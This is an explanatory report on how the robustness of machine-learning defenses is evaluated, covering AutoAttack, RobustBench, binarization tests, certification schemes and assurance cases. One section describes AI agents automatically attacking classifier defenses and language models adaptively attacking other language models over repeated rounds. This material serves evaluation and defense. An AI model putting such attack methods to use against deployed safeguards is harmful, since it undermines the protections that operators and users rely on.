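The attack tries to push this ratio up to zero, where the right category and the highest-scoring wrong one tie. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is −2/4, or −0.5. If a designer multiplies every score by 1,000, the ratio is still −0.5 (−2,000/4,000), so inflating the scores no longer hides the model's weaknesses. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong category at a time and tries the nine with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong category.

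The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack also follows gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that makes the model make a mistake. Square Attack tries random changes and checks how they affect the model's scores, without using gradients. It stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. This rule matters because each attack does badly on some models, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

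| Designers of the model | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, ratio (%) | FAB (%) | Square (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020, without adversarial training | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

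An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy version would have measured Pang's model at 89.48% accuracy, when its accuracy under the ratio version was zero. The ratio version was the most reliable of the four attacks. On deterministic models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack.

Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack's settings in advance, so the user supplies only the model, the images and the perturbation budget. A designer who runs it honestly should therefore get nearly the same number as an outsider, which isn't true of an attack the designer has to build. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

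### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by how well they withstand AutoAttack and any stronger reported attack. Croce and colleagues, who maintain it, run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' results. Designers must have a public paper and share their checkpoint with the maintainers, but the checkpoint doesn't have to be public. If designers run AutoAttack themselves and don't supply a checkpoint, the maintainers may list the model temporarily and mark the result as unverified.

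The leaderboard's maintainers accept only defenses that AutoAttack can test properly. A model must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and classify images without running an optimization procedure each time. These rules exclude DiffPure, which adds random noise, and the version of Sabre whose gradient was exactly zero. The leaderboard is therefore least useful for the unusual mechanisms whose reported robustness tends to drop sharply under independent evaluation. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may bias the ranking and plan to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses.

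RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has found. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255, which was trained using 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71% for both.

The second-place model, which adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading model, shows why both figures are useful. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, so MeanSparse seemed to add about 1.6 points. When evaluators calculated gradients using a smooth stand-in for MeanSparse, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the leading model's. The same thing happened when the designers added MeanSparse to another model. Its accuracy was 71.07% without MeanSparse. With MeanSparse, it was 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the modified attack.

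AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack should normally add little to those attacks, so a larger drop suggests that something is interfering with the gradients. RobustBench marks the models that trigger the warning, but neither MeanSparse model has that mark.

The two accuracy figures are identical for 83 of the 99 models on the list (one of them undefended). AutoAttack may have measured those models' robustness accurately, or nobody may have tried a better attack.

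RobustBench also distributes many of the models in a shared collection, which had more than 80 by 2021. Users can load a model with two lines of code. The collection helps researchers develop attacks as well as evaluate defenses. They used to test new attacks mostly on models from the same two teams, and some attacks may have become specialized for those models.

### One defense measured several ways

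AutoAttack can correctly show that a defense is weak and still greatly overstate its robustness. Xiao's defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can therefore change which values are kept and make the output jump abruptly.

| Network | Budget | Measurement | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
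| DenseNet-121 | 0.031 | Designers' report | 52.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.031 | AutoAttack | 18.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.031 | Square Attack restarted 30 times | 7.40 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 8/255 | Designers' report | 50.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 8/255 | Attack tailored to the defense | 0.16 |

The budgets are practically the same (0.031 is about 7.9/255), but the networks differ, so the 0.16% isn't a further fall from 18.50%. The robustness gap is 45 points for DenseNet-121 and almost 50 for ResNet-18.

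Tramèr and colleagues designed the tailored attack after plotting the model's error around individual images. The error stayed flat over a very short distance, then jumped to a new level. A gradient describes only the flat stretch around one point, not the jumps. To find the overall slope, the team averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image and repeated this for 100 steps, which took two million gradients per image. AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient steps on an image it can't break, plus the 5,000 queries of Square Attack. A standard test has to run on every model, so it can't compute two million gradients for each image in case the defense is of this kind.

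AutoAttack was still informative here. It put Xiao's model far below the designers' figure and below Madry's older model. It also prompted the RobustBench maintainers to look more closely, and this case led them to create the warning. Tramèr and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the thirteen defenses they studied. They write that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

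### Tuning to the test, and small pictures

Designers can tune a defense to a test they know, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a defense and publishes the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. That variant may be the most robust, or it may just happen to hinder AutoAttack's four attacks. In the second case, an outsider who reruns AutoAttack will get the same inflated accuracy.

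Croce and colleagues recognize this risk. They invite outsiders to submit results from other attacks, and they intend to replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently beats it with similar compute. But this depends on volunteers, and Croce and colleagues say that an earlier site, RobustML, gave an incomplete picture because it relied entirely on outside evaluations and too few people submitted them.

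Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's changes are too easy to detect at the usual budget of 8/255. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, then used a simple detector to check the images' frequency patterns for tampering. AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, but the detector caught every altered image. DeepFool, an older attack that looks for very small changes, both fooled the classifier and escaped detection in 53% of attempts.

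This is weak evidence that AutoAttack is the wrong test. AutoAttack wasn't set up to evade a detector, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors with attacks designed to evade them. A claim of robustness at 8/255 also covers every change within that limit, including conspicuous ones.

Their doubts about image size are harder to dismiss. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. On ImageNet images shrunk to that width, 11% of AutoAttack's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with 4.3% at 64 pixels. Results on tiny images may therefore be a poor guide to results on larger ones. In 2021, RobustBench had 63 CIFAR-10 models in its main ranking and only six for ImageNet.

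RobustBench's maintainers describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result on the benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in real use. A high rank on its leaderboard is best taken as evidence of robustness under one narrow threat model.

### Testing the attack instead of the defense

An evaluator can also check whether an attack is good enough to find a weakness that is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to do this called the binarization test, which works as follows for each test image:

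1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image. Some are well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one is right at its limit.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has only two categories. Train that layer to put the original image and the inner copies in one category and the copies at the limit in the other.
3. Check that the new layer sorts all of these images correctly. If it does, at least one allowed change is certain to alter the model's answer. If it doesn't, skip the image.
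4. Run the designers' original attack on the modified model and see whether it finds such a change.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. It must also do much better than random guessing, because otherwise the planted weakness was too easy to find. Defenses that try to detect altered images require an additional test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will tend to fail this test.

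Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Two of the defenses had no published break at the time. One, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the designers' attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found that part of the network kept changing during the attack, so they froze that part and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The corrected attack passed the test perfectly and cut the defense's accuracy to 1% or less. The other defense was a detector by Yang and colleagues, who had evaluated it with an attack that ignored the detector. A new attack reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

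Passing the binarization test doesn't make an evaluation sound, since the two that passed were also flawed. One used an attack that moved away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this because the modified model makes no mistakes before the attack. In the other, random guessing found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

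Later evaluators had broken eleven of these defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. But four of the thirteen improved attacks also failed the test, including Tramèr and colleagues' attack on Mixup Inference and two attacks from AutoAttack. The 43.9% that Tramèr and colleagues measured for Mixup Inference may therefore still overstate its robustness, and they wrote that their attack could be improved.

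The thirteen defenses aren't a fair sample of published work, because most were chosen after someone had broken them. The person running the test also sets its difficulty, so a designer could make it too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier only until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the result with random guessing. Anyone with the designers' model and attack code can repeat this. A reader who finds that an attack fails the test has good reason to distrust the reported number, even without knowing how to break the defense.

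### What AI agents can break

An AI agent is a language model that can write and run code, then use the results to choose its next step. Unlike AutoAttack, it can detect that a filter is destroying the gradient and try to work around the filter. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents do this. The agent gets a defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defended model.

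The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half of what it was without an attack. The first version appeared in March 2025, and Carlini and colleagues added stronger results in the conference version that July:

| Agent | Version | Real defenses broken (%) | Simplified defenses broken (%) |
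|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 13 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Conference | 30 | 79 |
| Several agents combined | Conference | 37 | 87 |

The agents did much better when the code was short and clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defenses running in the form it needed, and obtained gradients for 22. It managed a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defenses written with a long-outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Many of their failures had little to do with how robust the defenses were.

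An attack can succeed by the benchmark's definition without refuting the designers' claim. One model in Croce and Hein's study had an accuracy of 83.11% without an attack, and its designers reported 41.4% under attack. Because 41.4% is slightly less than half of 83.11%, the designers' own attack would count as a success under the benchmark's rule.

A failed attack by an agent with these success rates is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a new defense is breakable, and the agent breaks 37% of breakable defenses. If the agent fails, that chance drops only to about 72%. If the agent could break 95% of breakable defenses, the same failure would lower it to about 17%. Evaluators therefore need to know how often an agent finds a weakness when one exists, and planted weaknesses like those in the binarization test could help measure this.

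These scores are from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then, so the best ones could probably score well above 37% now. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents had devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Agents may be most useful for language-model defenses, which have no equivalent of AutoAttack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues still described automated attacks on language models as slow and expensive. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark, tested language models as attackers in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time with their first message, but 8.3–19.0% of the time when they could see the replies and adapt over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single agent may miss many weaknesses.

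### If the designer runs the agent

An agent run by the defense's designer is not an independent evaluator, even if it chooses its own attacks. The designer still picks the model, writes its instructions, sets its budget, and decides when it should stop and whether to report the result. If the same model helped build the defense, it may also miss the same weaknesses when attacking it that it missed when building it.

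Selective reporting would be especially easy with agents because rerunning one takes little effort and can give a different result. Suppose an agent breaks a weak defense in 80% of its runs. A designer who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one failed attack (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and could publish only that run. AutoAttack's rule would prevent this if the designer had to report every run and count an image as broken when any run broke it.

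None of this affects a successful attack, so designers should use agents to look for weaknesses before they publish. Independence matters when the agent finds nothing and the designer presents that as evidence of robustness.

Someone else could run the agent instead, as the RobustBench maintainers do with AutoAttack. A conference could run several agents on each submitted defense, choosing the agents and their instructions itself and giving the designers no say in when the agents stop. The most expensive agent in the first AutoAdvExBench tests cost $3.74 per defense, so running it on 100 submissions would have cost less than $400, though stronger agents working for longer would cost more. The conference could also publish the agents' logs, as *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* does for the first AutoAdvExBench runs. Readers could then see whether an agent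 had tried several sensible attacks on a defense or had spent its time trying to install the software.

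## How does security certification separate designers from evaluators, and does it work?

In a certification scheme, a laboratory that didn't design the product tests it, and a public body reviews the laboratory's work. But in most schemes the designer chooses and pays the laboratory. Evidence from payment terminals, a military aircraft and factory pollution suggests that outside evaluators often fail when nobody checks them. They do much better when someone other than the designer picks, pays and checks them.

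### Who does what in a Common Criteria evaluation

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines four roles. A sponsor requests the evaluation, a developer makes the product, an evaluator tests it, and an evaluation authority runs the scheme and issues certificates. One company may be both sponsor and developer, but separate organizations must fill the other roles.

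The developer states its claims in a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it faces and the protection it offers. The sponsor then has to supply the evidence, which at the higher levels includes design documents and source code. Laboratories therefore get material that outside researchers testing machine learning defenses often lack, though they may have to keep it confidential.

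The evaluator works for a licensed laboratory, follows a prescribed list of tasks, and gives a pass or fail verdict on each requirement. If any verdict is a fail, the product fails. The laboratory justifies its verdicts in a report to the authority, which monitors the evaluation and decides whether to issue a certificate.

The 2022 edition has the same technical content as the corresponding ISO standards. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's 263-page *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects both.

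### How hard the laboratory must attack

The part of the standard closest to a robustness evaluation is vulnerability analysis, known as AVA_VAN. It has five levels:

| Level | What the evaluator searches | How the evaluator searches | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public information about the product | Looks for known weaknesses | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the manuals, specification, design and security architecture | Without a set structure | Basic |
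| AVA_VAN.3 | Also part of the source code or hardware design | Concentrates on parts that look suspicious | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Also the rest of the source code or hardware design | Follows a plan that covers all the evidence | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

At every level, the evaluator has to attack the product as well as read about it. From the second level up, the evaluator lists possible flaws, ranks them by likelihood and severity, and designs attacks to test for them. The list must cover ways to bypass the protection, tamper with it, defeat it directly, spy on the product as it runs, and exploit users' mistakes. The evaluator also has to document the attacks in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them.

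At the two lowest levels, evaluators don't have to know the latest research. From the third level up, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board expects them to search conference papers and university theses, where most attacks on machine learning defenses first appear. A laboratory could therefore evaluate an image classifier at the second level and miss a published attack on the classifier's defense.

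### Scoring the attacker

The labels from "Basic" to "High" describe attack potential, the strength an attacker needs to carry out a particular attack. Evaluators calculate it by adding points for five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
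| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to only a few people) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (at least a month, or at least 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom equipment) |

A total of 0–9 points is Basic, 10–13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 is Moderate, 20–24 is High, and anything more is beyond High. If an attack that scores 21 succeeds, the product fails AVA_VAN.5 but can still pass AVA_VAN.4. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board warns that the point values have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting for different technologies.

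The methodology includes a worked example about guessing a PIN. The shortest PIN allowed has four different digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Banning the 14 rising and falling sequences leaves 5,026. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average and can make 60 an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. The attack scores one point for time and none for skill or tools, because a layperson could do it with standard equipment. Evaluators could disagree about the points for access, but the total would still be well within the Basic range.

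No similar calculation works for most machine learning defenses. With the PIN, the evaluator can count the possibilities and knows that the attacker can do no better than guess. An image classifier allows far more possible changes, but an attacker can use gradients to find a harmful one in seconds. The score therefore reflects only the easiest attack anyone has found, and an easier one may exist.

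The scale can still be applied to attacks described earlier. Carlini broke one version of the Sabre defense on the day he received it. His attack scores 6 points for expertise and none for anything else, because it took no more than a day, the code was public, access was unlimited and an ordinary computer was enough. A score of 6 is rated Basic, so Sabre would fail at every level. If he had needed two months, the score would have been 13, and Sabre could have passed the two lowest levels.

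Keeping a model's weights secret also raises the score. If Carlini had needed weights that only a few employees could see, the attack would have scored 11 points higher, for a total of 17, and Sabre could have passed AVA_VAN.3 without being any more robust. Researchers who test machine learning defenses usually assume that the attacker has the weights. A company could reasonably count secrecy as protection, but it should also report the score without it.

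Evaluators must also report residual vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the evaluation assumes could exploit. FMV, the defense agency that runs Sweden's scheme, asks only for those that the next category of attacker could exploit, because evaluators usually don't notice attacks that require a much stronger one.

### Other ways to grade independence

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, divides the work similarly. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and a program run by the US and Canadian governments reviews the laboratory's report before validating the module. A laboratory can't test a module it helped design. FIPS laboratories mostly check modules against a fixed list of requirements, which is more like running AutoAttack on a machine learning defense. Under AVA_VAN, Common Criteria evaluators also have to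 look for weaknesses that aren't on any list, which is more like designing an adaptive attack.

Safety standards require more independence when a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows an independent person to assess systems at the lowest of its four levels but requires an independent organization at the highest. At the levels between, it recommends more independence if the design is new or complex, or if the developers have little experience with similar designs. The same rule would be sensible for machine learning, since reported robustness tends to collapse for new kinds of defense.

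ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, requires the assessor of the most safety-critical systems to be independent of the department that developed them, including its management, resources and authority to release the product, though the assessor can work for the same company. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires an independent assessment of the safety case and also accepts an in-house assessor who is independent enough.

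### Two approved payment terminals

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) found cheap ways to steal card details from two approved PIN entry devices, the terminals on which shoppers type their PINs. The two models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, were among the most widely used in Britain. The researchers bought theirs online for less than $20 each.

When a shopper paid, the PIN and a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip passed between the card and the terminal unencrypted. A thief who recorded both could make a fake magnetic-strip card and use it at cash machines that didn't check the chip.

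The Ingenico had a switch to detect opening, a sensor mesh to detect drilling, and a processor sealed in a solid compound. But the compartment for optional cards at the back was unprotected, and the researchers could reach the data line through it with a bent paperclip. This set off no alarm and left no marks on the outside. They tapped the Dione by drilling a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserting a needle. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop for a BBC program, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN.

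Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. Visa accepted a terminal if, for example, planting a PIN-stealing bug in it would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the UK banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. According to Drimer and colleagues, neither terminal met Visa's requirements, and the Ingenico didn't meet APACS's either.

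The problem was partly technical. The individual components were well protected, but their designers had no short document explaining how the whole system worked and which connections mattered most. The card system's core specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing.

Drimer and colleagues also blamed the way evaluators are paid. A manufacturer chooses and pays its own laboratory, so it will prefer a cheap and lenient one. Competition for customers then pushes laboratories to lower their standards. The authorities that license laboratories are supposed to prevent this, but the researchers knew of none that had withdrawn a license. The banks had little reason to demand better, because they often blamed customers for fraud. They had also saved about $1 a card on roughly 70 million accounts by issuing cards that couldn't encrypt PINs.

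### What the authorities replied

GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for Britain's Common Criteria certification body, replied that no Common Criteria body had certified either terminal. Anyone can use the published criteria to evaluate a product, but a certification body is involved only if the product goes through certification. The body then checks that the security target is valid and that the laboratory has tested the product properly. The British body did not know of these two terminals.

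GCHQ also defended its oversight of laboratories, saying that regular audits and the certification body's involvement in each evaluation prevented a decline in standards. Withdrawing a license was a last resort, and the absence of withdrawals could equally mean that milder measures worked.

APACS had approved the Ingenico device based on a secret report by a laboratory it refused to name. APACS denied that the evaluation was defective and refused to withdraw the devices, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had easier options.

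The case is strong evidence against relying on a secret evaluation that no public authority has reviewed. Given GCHQ's distinction between evaluation and certification, it doesn't show whether full certification would have caught the problem. But few shopkeepers or cardholders would know that "Common Criteria evaluated" and "Common Criteria certified" mean different things, and GCHQ objected only to false use of the second phrase.

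The laboratories may also have had an impossible task. Drimer and colleagues proposed another attack, not yet built, in which a thin circuit hidden in the card slot would avoid all the tamper protection. They doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every such terminal, and its customers would have gone to other laboratories.

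They suggested paying outsiders to find flaws in certified products that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 per vulnerability for products certified at EAL3, the third of the Common Criteria's seven assurance levels, and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification bodies would pay, which would give them a reason to discipline careless laboratories.

Full certification can miss serious flaws too. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed how to extract a secret key from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The attack requires physical access and special equipment, so it is much harder than an attack with a paperclip. Cases like this don't show how often certification fails, because evaluators also find flaws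 that developers fix before the public hears of them.

### An adviser who didn't read the reports

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and another company, QinetiQ, had served as the independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified," and had not made this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ didn't check whether BAE had assessed the hazards properly, and it approved the work without having read BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown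 for decades.

QinetiQ worked for the Ministry's project team, not for BAE, so the designer wasn't paying its own evaluator. That separation didn't help, because nobody checked that QinetiQ had done the work. An assurance case should therefore record what an independent evaluator examined and tried, as well as the evaluator's name and conclusion.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's environmental regulator.

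The usual system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their auditors. Factories in the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the required measurements.

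The study covered 473 factories. The team randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

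The other 240 factories kept the usual system. Late in the second year, the team had engineers repeat measurements at some of these factories too, to compare the honesty of the two groups of auditors. About six months after the last audits, the team measured pollution at factories in both groups.

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. Many were suspiciously close to the limit, on the legal side. Under the new system, these false readings were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common.

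Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from selecting more honest auditors.

More truthful reporting also led factories to cut pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

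Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They found some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

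### Which features of independence does the evidence support?

The evidence best supports schemes in which someone other than the designer chooses the evaluator, pays them enough to do the work properly and checks the results. Only the Gujarat study tested these features experimentally, and it tested them together, so a scheme that adopted just one might not get the same benefit.

Licensing outside evaluators isn't enough to make their reports reliable. Gujarat's usual auditors were licensed and nominally faced severe penalties, but more than a quarter of their readings were false. Nimrod is only one case, but it shows that an evaluator may do almost nothing even when the designer isn't paying them, so evaluators' work needs checking even when there is no obvious conflict of interest.

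The payment terminals provide stronger evidence for publishing evaluation reports than for oversight by a public authority. The evaluation failed without such oversight, but nobody tested the same terminals with it. APACS kept its report secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the laboratory had missed the attack, misjudged its cost or never looked for it.

Checking an evaluator's work is harder for robustness than for pollution. An engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions again and compare the two readings, but a second attack on a machine learning model exposes a careless evaluation only if the attack succeeds.

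An authority could get around this by sometimes giving a laboratory a model with a hidden weakness and checking whether it finds the weakness. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar proposal from economic theory, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The planted weaknesses that Zimmermann and colleagues used to test attacks could be a starting point. These models would have to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones, because otherwise laboratories would try harder on them.

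### What carries over poorly to learned models

A Common Criteria evaluator compares a product with its security target. This works well when the developer can say exactly what the product must do, such as a payment terminal that must not reveal the PIN. For an image classifier, the developer can promise the correct label for any change of up to 8/255 per pixel, but no complete rule defines the correct label for every photograph. For a chatbot, even experts may disagree about which answers are harmful. A laboratory could still certify a narrow claim, but buyers might assume the certificate covers much more.

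The pass-or-fail verdict also suits learned models poorly. If a classifier has 60% robust accuracy, many of the attacks that succeed on the other 40% of images would be rated Basic, so the classifier would fail at every level if its security target required correct answers on every image. The developer could promise 60% instead, but the points system rates only the difficulty of an attack. A scheme for learned models would also need to measure the share of inputs on which the attack works.

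The higher AVA_VAN levels rely on evaluators reading the design and the source code. This still helps with the ordinary software around a model, such as Sabre's filter, where reading the code revealed serious errors. But nobody can find the inputs on which a model will fail by reading its billions of weights, so full access to the weights helps evaluators mainly by making their attacks stronger.

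AVA_VAN also excludes attacks that depend on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. Evaluators check that the product implements the algorithm correctly and leave the algorithm itself to cryptographers, who may spend years publicly trying to break it. Most machine learning defenses haven't had that scrutiny, and the method itself often fails. A laboratory that checked only a defense's implementation would miss most of the failures described earlier.

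A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and the evaluator has to confirm that the version tested is the one named in the security target. Companies change AI systems often, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's safeguards. With ordinary software, a developer can often show that a small change does not affect the security functions, but retraining a model may change its answers to inputs unrelated to the purpose of the update. The laboratory would therefore have to attack the new version again.

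## How much weight does an author's own number deserve in an assurance case?

An author's own number deserves little weight as evidence that a defense is robust, especially if the defense relies on a new mechanism. Nearly all published defenses pass their designers' tests, whether or not they work. The number is much more convincing when it shows that the defense performs poorly.

### From a test result to a claim

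An assurance case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. Suppose a company wants to show that its traffic-sign reader keeps working under attack. One narrower claim might be "robust accuracy is at least 50% when no pixel changes by more than 8/255". As evidence, the company cites the designers' test, in which the model correctly classified 600 of 1,000 attacked images.

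*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the step from evidence to claim into two. The first step goes from the evidence to a "measured" claim about what happened in the test, here that the model correctly classified 600 of 1,000 images under this particular attack. The second goes from there to a "useful" claim about what the result means, here that robust accuracy is at least 50%. Any condition that the second step depends on goes into a separate "sideclaim".

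In this example, the sideclaim is that the attack finds a harmful change for nearly every image that has one, and almost all the doubt is about whether this is true. The choice of images adds much less doubt, because the standard error is about 1.5 points and the result is 10 points above the target. But if the attack missed harmful changes to more than 100 of the 600 images that survived it, fewer than half of the test images are actually robust.

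An author's number can be correct and still not support a broader claim about the system. In *TIGARS*, a study of how to assure autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) argue that robustness to small changes around individual inputs is not evidence that the whole system is robust. For instance, a defense tested against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel may not withstand a sticker on a stop sign, which can change pixels by more than that.

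### What kind of doubt is "tested only by its designers"?

A defeater is a stated reason for doubting part of an assurance case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. Suppose a defense's designers report 50% robust accuracy. An outsider's attack that cuts the figure to 32% rebuts their claim. If only the designers have tested the defense, that fact undercuts the claim because it weakens the inference from the test result, but it leaves open whether the defense works. A figure reported by a defense's designers can still be right, as Qin and colleagues' was when outsiders checked it with AutoAttack.

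Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader who finds an error in a proof no longer has a reason to believe the theorem, even though the error doesn't show that the theorem is false. They also think the default assumption should be that a defense is not robust, just as mathematicians don't accept a theorem until someone proves it.

The distinction affects what the company has to do next:

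| Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the designers have attacked the defense | Undercutting | A serious attempt by outsiders that fails to break the claim |
| The designers' attack misses planted weaknesses | Undercutting | A corrected attack, run again on the real defense |
| An outsider's attack leaves 32% accuracy | Rebutting | Proof that the attack broke the rules, or else a weaker claim |

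A mathematical certificate of at least 50% robust accuracy would make the first two irrelevant, since its validity doesn't depend on how hard anyone attacked.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method that Bloomfield and Rushby use, recommends searching for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, partly to counter confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of each defeater's rationale (such as a known limit of an evaluation method), assumptions and possible impact. The record is most useful when somebody dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can check the reasons. The designers' expertise would be a poor reason here, because so many expert evaluations have failed.

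### What a pass adds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a passed test should change someone's mind. Let R mean that a defense really meets its robustness claim. Then

P(R | pass) = P(pass | R) · P(R) / [P(pass | R) · P(R) + P(pass | not R) · P(not R)].

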